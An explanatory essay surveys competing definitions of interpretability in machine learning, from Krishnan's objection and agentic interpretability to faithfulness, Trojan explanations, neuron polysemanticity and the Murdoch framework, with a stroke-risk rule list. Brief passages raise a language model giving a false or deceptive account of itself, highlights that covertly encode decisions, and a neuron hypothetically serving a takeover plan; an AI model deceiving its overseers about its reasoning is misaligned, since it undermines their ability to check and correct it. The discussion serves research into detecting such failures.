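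### Krishnan's objection

Doshi-Velez and Kim want explanations because explanations help people check whether a system meets other goals, such as safety. In 2020, the philosopher Maya Krishnan asked why people shouldn't pursue those goals directly. Her paper *Against Interpretability* begins with the vagueness of the terms, according to Pedeferri's 2021 summary of the same name. Calling a system interpretable when people can understand it doesn't explain what it means to understand an algorithm, or whether people should understand the prediction, the inner workings or the justification.

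Krishnan then argues that causes are not justifications. If someone is asked why she gave an answer and describes how her neurons fired, she has given a cause but not a reason. An account of the path through a neural network may be just as unhelpful. Finally, Krishnan argues that interpretability is only a means to ends such as fairness, and that there may be other ways to reach them. She does not claim that her case for giving up the concept is decisive.

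The charge of vagueness is fair to the 2017 definition alone, but less fair to the tests that came with it. Forward simulation gives "understand" a definite meaning, though a narrow one. Another reply, from Buchholz (2022) in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, is to specify what to explain, to whom and for what purpose before choosing a method. In his example, Anne thinks a lender refused her because her salary is too low, but her application contained transposed digits. A counterfactual giving the salary she needed would correct her belief only if it also included the salary on file.

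Justifying a decision is different from explaining what caused it. Miller describes a justification as an argument that a decision is good, which need not describe how the system reached it. But people often need to know the cause in order to test the justification. If the lender defends refusing Dana by pointing to her late payments, and an experiment shows that they didn't affect the network's decision, the defence fails. A list of neuron activations wouldn't settle whether the payments mattered, but a simpler causal finding would.

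Others share Krishnan's view that interpretability is a means to an end. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that once researchers had formal definitions of fairness and privacy, rigorous work on both flourished without interpretability. In *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, Kim and Doshi-Velez list performance tests before and after release, and properties guaranteed by design, alongside interpretable models. In medicine, Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* discusses reliabilism, which bases confidence in a model on its proven reliability, as a rival to explainable AI. The disagreement is therefore about how many goals people can state fully enough to test. Equal approval rates for men and women are one such goal, because a lender can check them by counting approvals.

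The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk is a harder case for Krishnan, because it would have passed a test on similar hospital records. Testing it directly would have required either a trial in which doctors acted on its predictions, putting patients at risk, or someone who already suspected a problem with asthma. A doctor reading the model's rules could have spotted the problem at once. Explanation was useful here because it suggested what to test. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* similarly argues that opacity makes a system harder to evaluate for accuracy and fairness, and makes it harder for people to seek recourse.

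The incompleteness argument shows why people need help, but not that explanations provide it. For an explanation to help the doctor, it has to include the rule about asthma, the model has to really use that rule, and the doctor has to notice it. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) says that an interpretable model gives people an argument for or against trusting it, which is "clarity, not a guarantee". *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) reports a growing recognition that explainability gives inadequate support to ends such as challenging a decision, and points to counterfactuals and recourse as closer to what people need. But a counterfactual is also an explanation, so this is a reason to choose explanations to suit their purpose rather than do without them.

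For some purposes, understanding is itself the goal, so there is no more direct route. A test score can't replace an explanation for a scientist who wants to know why a drug works, or for the Austrian customer to whom the Court of Justice granted one she could understand. Krishnan's objection therefore succeeds against requiring interpretability of AI systems in general. When people can state a goal and test for it, they should do so rather than accept an explanation instead. The objection is much weaker when nobody yet knows what to test for.

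### Explanation as a conversation

Eight years later, Been Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt et al., 2025) that a language model should help people understand it through conversation. They call a method agentic if the model takes the initiative over several turns and gradually infers what the user knows and misunderstands. The user in turn develops a better mental model of the system, which she can use to predict its behavior. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals.

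This takes Miller's social account further than a printed explanation can. If Dana's follow-up questions showed that she blamed her income, the model could tell her that income hardly mattered. Kim and colleagues also value human understanding for its own sake, since they worry that people will fall behind increasingly capable models. They imagine a chess system that infers which ideas a player already understands, then sets puzzles to teach a strategy no human has discovered.

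Their main test resembles forward simulation. Let c = f(x, y) be a concept that the function f assigns to an input x and an output y, for example whether the model would judge y a good response. After the conversation, the user predicts c for new cases, and the researchers compare her predictions with the model's judgments. If they can't query f, they measure success at a further task, for example by checking whether the chess player's rating rises.

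When the user wants to improve the model, the test is instead whether she can turn it into a new model that scores better on average on a concept she cares about. Kim and colleagues accept that this may just measure model improvement, which other methods might achieve more easily. They reply that a model's proactive help can be added to any method, but their reply doesn't show how much of the improvement came from anyone's understanding.

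Conversations are also hard to evaluate. Researchers can show the same saliency map to 100 people, but in a conversation each person's replies affect what the model writes next. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop" and concede that it makes controlled comparisons and replication very difficult. It also rules out most functionally-grounded evaluation, because there is little of the method to test without a person. They suggest that language models could play the human's part during development.

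*Agentic-imodels* (2026) similarly uses language models as the readers in its interpretability tests. The test scores correlated strongly with how well AI agents performed on later tasks, but according to the paper, it is unclear how well the scores measure interpretability for humans. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 standard, such scores are a proxy that still needs to be validated with people.

A more basic problem is that the model may give a false account of itself. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to teach the rules of their language. Deception would be worse, and they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes uses where a model might mislead its user. They also suggest questioning a model while altering its internal parts, so that researchers can compare its answers with what the alterations reveal, but this is still a proposal.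 Testing the user's predictions against the model's behaviour offers some protection, since an appealing but false explanation should lead to wrong predictions, but it detects only errors that show up in the cases tested.

### The analyst and the recipient

The phrase "understandable to a human" does not specify which human. An analyst at the lender may understand an attribution but give Dana an explanation that means nothing to her. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, distinguishes what the analyst can inspect from what the recipient understands. The analyst interprets the data, the model and its output, then selects some findings and communicates them. The recipient interprets that account using her own knowledge, and may take it to mean something else. Zhong uses "explainability" for the capacity to construct and communicate such an account, and "interpretability" for how well an observer can understand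 a model or an explanation of it.

The framework requires a record of each claim's source, the operation that produced it, and its assumptions and limitations. Gaps stay marked as unresolved. Suppose the lender had combined Dana's features into a single "stability index" and the attribution gave it 15 points. The calculation could be correct, but the record would not link the index to anything Dana recognises. A rule list shows the lender's rules but doesn't by itself explain why the lender approved her neighbour. If a language model writes the final letter, it may only put recorded claims into words, and any new claim needs its own evidence.

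Zhong tested the framework by applying it to three published methods, chosen for their variety, without a second coder or a user study. The framework describes how someone produced an explanation, but a complete record is not evidence that the explanation is true or that anyone understood it. Zhong proposes checking whether independent coders describe a method the same way, whether the claims about the model are correct, and whether the intended recipients understand more or make better decisions. Zhong wants these kinds of evidence kept separate.

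## Interpretability as a true account of the model's computation

Some researchers define interpretability without reference to the reader, so an explanation succeeds if it reports what the model did, even if nobody finds it convincing. Suppose the lender's network rated Dana as risky because it had learned to treat incomes just under £31,000 as a warning sign. An explanation that reported this would be correct, even though a loan officer would think it absurd.

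### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that many researchers confuse two properties of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. They list "descriptive accuracy", the term Murdoch and colleagues use, among the many other names for faithfulness.

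An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a model with an added text generator that writes a reason for each decision. Developers train the generator on reasons written by people, so its sentences resemble human reasons, but the training doesn't compare them with the model's computation. If the lender trained a generator on its officers' old refusal letters, it might learn to give late payments as the usual reason for refusal. Dana would then receive that reason whether or not the network had used her late payments.

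Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one is most dangerous when somebody acts on the explanation. A judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with a reason may assume that the prediction was based on that reason. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful reason could be the worst case here, because the judge's belief has legal consequences.

They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in scoring its faithfulness. People want an explanation because they don't understand the model, so they have nothing to compare the explanation with and can only rate how convincing it seems. Answer keys written by people have the same defect. A researcher might ask volunteers to underline the words that justify a film review's rating, then score explanations by how well they match the underlining. This rewards an explanation for finding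 the words the model should have used, so it can penalise a faithful explanation of a model that relied on the wrong ones.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded tests, which measure whether people work better with an explanation, can show that the explanation is useful without showing that it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so they would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented the model.

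The argument excludes people's judgments of an explanation's quality, but people can still take part in the evaluation. When an explanation can't make predictions itself, Jacovi and Goldberg accept forward simulation as a way to compare it with the model. People read the explanation and predict the model's output, so nobody has to say whether the explanation is good.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that when a model is called "inherently interpretable", or readable by design, someone has to verify the claim. Their example is attention, the part of a language model that weights some words more heavily than others. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on whether they were one. The claim is easy to verify for the lender's short rule list, because the rules are the whole computation, but harder for Rudin's bird classifier, because its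 earlier layers are unreadable.

The definition of faithfulness has a gap of its own, since researchers have no standard account of what a model's "reasoning process" is. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests relied on three assumptions, which they did not necessarily endorse:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning about them is similar.
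- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.

Under the first assumption, a surrogate that copies every decision is faithful, even if it reaches those decisions in a completely different way. That is acceptable to someone who only wants to know how the lender treats applicants, but not to someone who wants to know how the network works.

Researchers had mostly used these assumptions to prove methods unfaithful by finding a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because a counterexample nearly always exists. An explanation loses information by simplifying the model, so it will be wrong for some inputs. They propose measuring the degree of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. Or it might be reliable only for some inputs, so the lender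 could trust Dana's attribution even if the method failed for very high earners.

They left the field the challenge of developing a measure that shows when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice". How faithful a method must be depends on its purpose, since an engineer looking for bugs can tolerate more error than a court can.

### When readers misunderstand a faithful explanation

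In a further paper, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, found the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They studied text classifiers built from two components. A selector, mₛ, chooses which words of a text x to highlight, and a predictor, mₚ, makes the decision from those words alone:

m(x) = mₚ(mₛ(x) ⊙ x)

Here mₛ(x) is a string of ones and zeros, and multiplying the input by it blanks out every word the selector didn't choose. Researchers had accepted these highlights as faithful because the highlighted words are provably the predictor's only input.

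But the selector can make the decision itself and encode it in which words it highlights. It might highlight words near the start of a review to signal "positive" and near the end to signal "negative". A reader would assume that the words themselves led to the decision, when only their position did. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation.

To test whether real systems allowed such codes, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess each system's decision from the pattern of highlights alone, without the words. On a set of film reviews, where random guessing gives 50% accuracy, the classifier scored 69% for one system and 54% for another. On news articles, where guessing gives 25%, it scored between 35% and 42% for the three systems tested. They acknowledge that these results don't prove the predictors used the pattern, but nothing in the design prevented it.

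A selector can also base its decision on one word and highlight another. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a review by someone who liked a film about the history of Iran but was disappointed that it was so short. The selector might rate the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then pass only "disappointed" to the predictor, which would also rate it as negative. The highlight would look sensible but hide the real basis of the decision.

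Jacovi and Goldberg explain these failures using the social science that Miller reviewed. People explain behaviour by describing what caused it and attributing a purpose to it, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". They do the same with machines. If a program always translates "doctor" with a masculine form, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men. A reader of highlights may suppose that the model summarised the review before deciding, or that it decided first and then looked for support.

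Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for "aligned faithfulness", which requires that the explanation describe the causes correctly and that the model behave as readers will infer from the explanation. Their design reverses the order of the steps, so the predictor decides from the full text before the selector picks out words as evidence. A final check confirms that those words alone lead to the same decision.

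This makes the reader part of the definition again. What counts as a Trojan depends on what the user expects, so one person may read a highlight correctly while another is misled by it. A highlight has no definite meaning until a reader interprets it, for example as "these words decided the answer", and faithfulness is a property of that interpretation. Plausibility is still not a measure of truth, because researchers can test the interpretation against the model without asking whether anyone finds it convincing.

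### What "mechanistic" means

Highlights show which parts of the input mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Anthropic (2023) described the procedure as breaking the network into components that are easier to understand than the whole, working out what each does and how they interact, and using this to reason about the whole network.

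*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) compared the work to reverse engineering, in which a programmer turns a compiled program back into "human-readable source code". *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes this passage as a statement of the field's original motives, which included anticipating problems in models not yet built. A printout of the lender's network would also be a true account, but mechanistic researchers want a human-readable one, meaning one that is short enough or familiar enough for a person to reason with.

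Researchers use "mechanistic" more loosely than these statements suggest. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe distinguished four senses of the word. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it makes causal claims about how a model produces its behaviour. In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals is mechanistic. The narrow cultural sense refers to a particular research community that developed alongside the older study of language systems, and the broad cultural sense covers the whole field of interpretability.

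The two technical senses require different standards of evidence. For example, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the length of a sentence from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, and the study is mechanistic in the broad sense. But the network may never use that information, so a causal claim would need an experiment that alters it and observes the effect on the output. Barez, Saphra and colleagues include work from as far back as the 1980s in the field's history, although the name came much later.

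Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi offered a stricter definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They require an explanation to be model-level (about the network itself rather than the larger product around it), ontic (referring to things that really exist inside the network), causal-mechanistic (tracing how causes lead to effects) and falsifiable (possible to prove wrong). None of these conditions concerns the reader. A surrogate rule list could match all the lender's decisions and still fail to meet this definition, because its rules need not correspond to anything in the network.

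Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. But over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at several levels of abstraction.

### Claims that could turn out to be wrong

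In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (May 2026), Lee, Liu and colleagues demand that interpretations be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They start from the limitation that ordinary testing can miss differences in how models reason. Two models can behave identically while one relies on sound reasoning and the other on shortcuts that will fail when conditions change. They think interpretation could reveal the difference, if people had good grounds to believe it.

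A claim is falsifiable if a test or an intervention on the model could show it to be wrong. Lee and colleagues repeat an earlier criticism that researchers often use heat maps to form intuitions without making testable claims. For example, "the network attends to late payments" is hard to refute, but a single run of the network can test the claim that removing the late payments will bring Dana's estimate below 20%.

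Reproducible claims hold across repeated runs and on data other than the data they were drawn from. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a program that translates English into Spanish and contains a neuron that causes it to choose the masculine article "el". In an artificial dataset where every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor" rather than "male", the program is choosing gender by profession, which may be an unwanted bias. Testing the program on a sentence about a male nurse could distinguish the two possibilities, which the original data cannot do.

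Finally, a predictive claim identifies inputs that will make the model fail, before anyone has seen it fail on them. This standard is the hardest to meet and would matter most to a company about to release a model.

Lee and colleagues find that many current mechanistic claims fall short. Much of their evidence concerns sparse autoencoders, separate models trained to re-express a network's internal activity as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. Changing one feature may alter several behaviours, or work on some inputs and fail on similar ones. Several features can also appear to control the same behaviour. In one case, researchers using chat-formatted text found a feature for refusing requests, but it failed to generalise to ordinary web text. This weakens the case for calling it a "refusal feature", even if the label seems natural.

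### Whether a neuron has one main job

To describe a network's computation, researchers have to choose which parts to describe. In 2023, Anthropic rejected neurons, the obvious choice, as a unit for human understanding because many seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons because those concepts rarely interfere with each other. This was a major reason for using sparse autoencoders.

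*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 15 October 2026) argued that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view. He studied the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. Another 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

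The figures come from preliminary audits, and software made at least some of the judgments. For one neuron that responds to the Titanic, a tool's explanation listed several unrelated functions. Closer inspection showed that the neuron's activity often predicted the word "boat". The tool missed this because its explanation was based only on the preceding text.

The count also depends on what Cammarata accepts as one job. If he includes weak activity, the Titanic neuron responds to sea voyages in general and the steam engines of the period. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He regards this as one job that has branched out, though someone else could reasonably count two. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against treating the percentage as precise.

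Comparisons with earlier work therefore need care. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer one. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The model was the same as in 2023, but the tools and the criterion were different.

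Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron", in a passage thezvi quotes. For years, researchers cited a neuron in an image model as an example of polysemanticity because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked for something the images had in common and saw a V shape. A clever enough observer can find a similarity between almost any two pictures, but the V-shape explanation also led to predictions that could have failed. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activity.

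IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Another count of the same kind could not settle this, because he and Cammarata disagree about which neurons qualify as having a single meaning.

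Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) partly avoid the problem in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. They group a neuron's activity into modes by what drives it and how later parts of the network use it. Whether a person would find the texts that activate it similar is secondary. In another Qwen model, they found that most neurons had either a single mode or one far more important than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

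They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and gave it to another language model, which acted as the judge. From the description, the judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which is easier to tell apart than closely related text. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its activity with the judge's word-by-word guesses, which undid 73% of the damage that the researchers considered recoverable. The descriptions are falsifiable claims in Lee and colleagues' sense, but they work less well for weak activity. Still, removing the weakest 92% of activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

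*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic on 23 November 2026, looked at what neurons contribute to the network as well as what activates them. A neuron's contribution is its activity multiplied by a fixed list of numbers, and it is added to a running total that later layers use. One neuron in a Llama model is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. In both of these otherwise unrelated cases, the neuron adds the name "John" to the total. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

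Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their figure describes what a neuron adds on a single occasion, while Cammarata's 90% describes the range of jobs a neuron has across all its activity, so their result does not strongly confirm his. For example, a neuron that added "John" on one occasion and "tornado" on another would count as adding one concept each time.

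Researchers have interpreted neurons' output using a tool called the J-lens and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons partly by their descriptions. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The descriptions would probably not have been this useful if they were mostly wrong.

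Researchers can compare neurons with other units by sparsity, which does not depend on whether people understand what the units mean. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features from sparse autoencoders, so a description built from neurons need not have more parts than one built from those features.

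None of these scores depends on a particular audience. People still rely on their own ideas when they decide that V shapes form one category, or that a password cracker and a Gospel are unrelated. The judge in Tigges and colleagues' tests is a language model, and its success is good evidence that the descriptions contain information about the neurons. A different experiment would have to test whether an auditor or an engineer could use them.

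Describing neurons one at a time also doesn't explain the behaviour of the whole network, which was the original aim. Cammarata expects the task to get easier as researchers describe more neurons, because each description limits what the neighbouring neurons could be doing. Nanda doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture. In the Hindustan Times's version of his objection, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside one that represents socks.

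## Interpretability as relevant knowledge: the Predictive, Descriptive, Relevant framework

*Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines interpretable machine learning as the extraction of "relevant knowledge" from a model about relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". Knowledge is relevant, in this sense, if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem, so a correct description of a network's neurons may be no use to a doctor or a loan applicant.

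In the most general sense, interpreting data means extracting information from them, which could include anything from designing an experiment to plotting its results. Interpretability would then mean little more than "statistics", so the Predictive, Descriptive, Relevant framework does not include a general definition of it.

### Knowledge about the data and about the model

The paper appeared in October 2019. In a preprint posted that January, Murdoch and colleagues had defined interpretable machine learning as using models to extract relevant knowledge about "domain relationships contained in data". Under this definition, a model is a tool for studying the domain its data describes. For example, a biologist might fit a model to learn about genes, or a lender might fit one to learn which borrowers default.

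An auditor wants to know about the model itself. If borrowers with incomes just under £31,000 repay as reliably as anyone else, the network that treats such incomes as a warning sign has learned a false relationship. An auditor who finds this pattern has discovered something that fits the October definition, because the network did learn the relationship, but not the January one, because she has learned nothing about borrowers.

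The January wording didn't fit the preprint's own examples either. In one, a classifier rated a "Mr. Z" as likely to be arrested. Race had the largest importance score of all his features, and Murdoch and colleagues concluded that the classifier was discriminating by race. This conclusion is about the classifier, and reaching it doesn't require knowing what really leads to arrests.

The wider definition creates an ambiguity. "Late payments raise the risk of default" could be a claim about borrowers or about the network, and either would count as interpretable machine learning. Readers need to know which one the author means, because the two claims can be false for different reasons.

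### Where the errors come in

Murdoch and colleagues place those mistakes within a cycle that they think describes most data science. The cycle begins with a problem, an audience and some data. The lender might want to know why borrowers default, to design better loans, or whether its network treats women fairly. The data can limit the answer before anyone fits a model. The lender has data only on people it agreed to lend to, so what it learns may not hold for the people it turned away.

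Next, the practitioner cleans the data, chooses features and fits one or more models. This step is the first source of error, because a model may poorly approximate the relationships in the data. She then does post hoc analysis, examining the fitted model for an answer to the original question. This is the second source of error, because the interpretation may poorly approximate what the model learned. If the answer isn't good enough, she changes the problem, the data or the model and repeats the process.

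Suppose that for borrowers like Dana, three late payments really add 14 points to the risk of default. The network has learned to add only 10, and a crude attribution method gives 6. The network and the method are each off by 4 points, so anyone who reads the attribution as a fact about borrowers will be off by 8. The errors can also cancel. If the method had given 14, it would have been right about borrowers by accident but wrong about the network, and a comparison with loan outcomes would not have revealed the error.

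Murdoch and colleagues want both predictive and descriptive accuracy to be as high as possible. They accept that an interpretation may still be useful when one of the two is low, but then they want outside confirmation, such as a new experiment.

### The three criteria

Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the relationships in the data. Researchers usually measure it on test cases, but Murdoch and colleagues don't think a good average on a convenient test set is enough. The test cases must resemble the population of interest, so good results at one hospital may be weak evidence of how the model will do at another. The distribution of errors also matters, because a network that is right for 90% of all applicants may be right for only 60% of those under 25. Murdoch and colleagues also warn against interpreting a model that changes dramatically when retrained on slightly less data.

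Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation method "objectively captures" what the model has learned. The interpretation is compared with the model, so it can be descriptively accurate by reporting the model's mistakes.

The last criterion is relevance, which Murdoch and colleagues call "relevancy". An interpretation is relevant if it "provides insight for a particular audience into a chosen domain problem". In genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model. Murdoch and colleagues add that these interpretations should be consistent. The patient's version can leave out most of what the statistician's contains but can't contradict it.

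Relevance also helps practitioners decide which kind of accuracy to give up when they can't have both. Someone checking a model for discrimination may care more about descriptive accuracy, because she needs to know what this model does, however well it predicts. Predictive accuracy is what matters to someone who uses interpretations only to find better features for the next model.

Murdoch and colleagues treat stability as a condition for trusting any interpretation, not as a fourth criterion. In one of their examples, from neuroscience, researchers showed images to macaque monkeys, recorded the responses of individual brain cells, and trained neural networks to predict those responses. They then generated the picture that would most excite each simulated cell. A different network might have produced a different picture, so the researchers fitted 18 models and optimised the picture over all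 of them. A pattern that appeared with only one model would probably have reflected that network rather than the monkey's brain.

### Changing the model or leaving it alone

Model-based interpretability can change predictive accuracy because it restricts the models that training may choose from. Let F be all the models the lender could fit, and S the rule lists among them with seven rules or fewer. On the training data,

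lowest error in S ≥ lowest error in F,

because the best model in S also belongs to F. The lender loses little if a short list happens to fit almost as well as anything else, and a lot if the pattern of default is complicated. On new loans, the short list may even do better, since it has less room to memorise quirks.

Murdoch and colleagues therefore say only that these methods "sometimes" reduce predictive accuracy, and they describe a case where making a model readable improved its predictions. Ice and cloud look alike in satellite images of the Arctic. After consulting climate scientists, researchers designed three simple features that separate the two, and a standard statistical classifier using only those features agreed well with experts' labels. The simplicity came from knowledge of the subject, so a lender that cut its model to three features chosen at random could not expect the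 same benefit.

A post hoc method doesn't change the network's output of 32% for Dana, so the researcher can improve only descriptive accuracy and relevance. Predictive accuracy can change in the next round of the cycle, though. If an explanation shows that a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, the developers can try to correct the classifier. Murdoch and colleagues listed this use of explanations as an open problem. Two years later, *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) described ways to build attributions into training to improve the network's predictions.

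Murdoch and colleagues prefer a readable model to a black box with an explanation added afterwards when the readable model predicts reasonably well and suits its audience. Rudin takes a similar position, but she argues from the danger of explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions, while Murdoch and colleagues argue from descriptive accuracy, which a simple model achieves with almost no extra work.

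### What counts as progress

Murdoch and colleagues consider a new interpretation method an improvement if it improves at least one of the three criteria "without unduly harming the others". A faster way to compute the same attributions would not qualify. The preprint mentioned computational efficiency and ease of use as less important areas for improvement, but the published paper leaves them out.

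Murdoch and colleagues don't specify how much harm to the other criteria is undue. The criteria have no common unit, so if a new rule list loses one point of accuracy but loan officers apply it correctly twice as often, the lender has to decide whether that is progress based on how much its mistakes cost. The standard is more useful for rejecting methods than for ranking them. Murdoch and colleagues complain that researchers often present a new kind of output, such as a heat map, without asking what problem it solves, and support it with a few hand-picked examples that look reasonable. Such a paper hasn't demonstrated a gain on any of the three criteria.

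Gains in predictive accuracy are easy to measure, but gains in descriptive accuracy and relevance are harder. Murdoch and colleagues describe two ways to evaluate relevance. The stronger is to use the method to solve a problem in the field it is meant for, and they call the relevance of a method that does this "indisputable". The other is to give people a task and see whether the interpretations help. They consider such studies vital, but researchers usually recruit participants from online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk rather than from the doctors or biologists who would use the method.

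An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows why the order makes sense. It tested a method that groups words or pixels into larger and larger clusters and scores each cluster's contribution to a prediction. Eleven people saw explanations of two models, one accurate and one that the researchers had damaged by randomising some of its weights, and had to say which was more accurate. When the models classified ImageNet photographs, participants did better than chance only with the new method, so its explanations contained information that people could use. But an engineer who wants the more accurate of two models can run both on test data, so the experiment doesn't establish that anyone needed the explanations. There would be less doubt if the explanations had helped solve a problem in biology or medicine, because someone would have wanted the answer anyway.

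Doshi-Velez and Kim had similarly ranked tests on real tasks above tests on simplified ones. "Indisputable" still seems too strong, because a team that solves a problem with an interpretation method also has a good model and a lot of expertise, and might have solved it without the method.

### The stroke list

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, puts people at risk of stroke, and doctors often estimate the risk with a points score called CHADS₂. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, used insurance records to build a rule list as an alternative to CHADS₂. Their data covered 12,586 patients, of whom 1,786 had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. They could choose from 4,148 factors, almost all of them drugs and medical conditions.

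Their program first collected conditions and pairs of conditions that were common enough to be useful. It then built lists by moving, adding or removing one rule at a time, favouring short lists that fitted the data. One resulting list has seven lines, and the first line that applies to a patient gives that patient's risk.

| Line | Risk of stroke within a year |
|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
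| Cerebrovascular disorder (a previous stroke) | 47.8% |
| Transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| Narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without tissue death | 15.8% |
| Altered state of consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
| Aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% |

A 75-year-old who has had a mini-stroke but neither of the conditions above it gets 23.8%. The low figure of 4.6% on the sixth line applies only to people who meet none of the first five conditions.

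Letham and colleagues measure predictive accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had a stroke above one who did not. The rule lists scored 0.756, better than CHADS₂, the score doctors already use (0.721), and a little worse than random forests, black-box models that combine hundreds of decision trees (0.774). Averaging the predictions of many lists raised the figure to 0.775, but they acknowledge that the averaged model is no longer interpretable.

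Those figures come from patients in the same insurance database, which covers Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. The study also required a year of records after diagnosis, so it may have missed patients who died during that year. By Murdoch and colleagues' standard, a hospital with different patients would need to test the list again.

Descriptive accuracy is as high as it can be, because the list is the whole model. On relevance, Murdoch and colleagues argue that even a nontechnical practitioner can quickly understand seven statements. This is plausible, but they infer it from the list's length and don't cite a test with doctors or patients, so their evidence is weaker than what either of the two approaches they recommend would provide.

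The published paper adds a warning, missing from the preprint, that the rules can change significantly when the model is retrained. This matters little to someone who only wants to understand the model that makes the predictions, but a great deal to someone who wants to learn about stroke. The 75-year-old's doctor can find the reason for the patient's 23.8% in the third line, but a researcher who reads that line as a discovery about the causes of stroke has to worry that a list trained on other patients would contain different conditions.

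Letham and colleagues were more optimistic. They trained the model five times, leaving out a different fifth of the patients each time, and found significant overlap among the rules in the resulting lists. They suggested that their lists may be more stable than decision trees, which are known for changing completely after small changes in the data. But any two training sets shared three-quarters of their patients, so some overlap in the rules would be expected. Comparing lists trained on two separate databases would be a harder test.

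### Iterative random forests and the fruit fly

The other case is Murdoch and colleagues' main example of an interpretation method that solved a problem in its own field. In a fruit-fly embryo, proteins called transcription factors bind to stretches of DNA called enhancers and so control which genes are active where. These proteins often work together. With 36 measurements for each stretch of DNA, there are 630 possible pairs and 7,140 possible triples, too many for biologists to test one by one.

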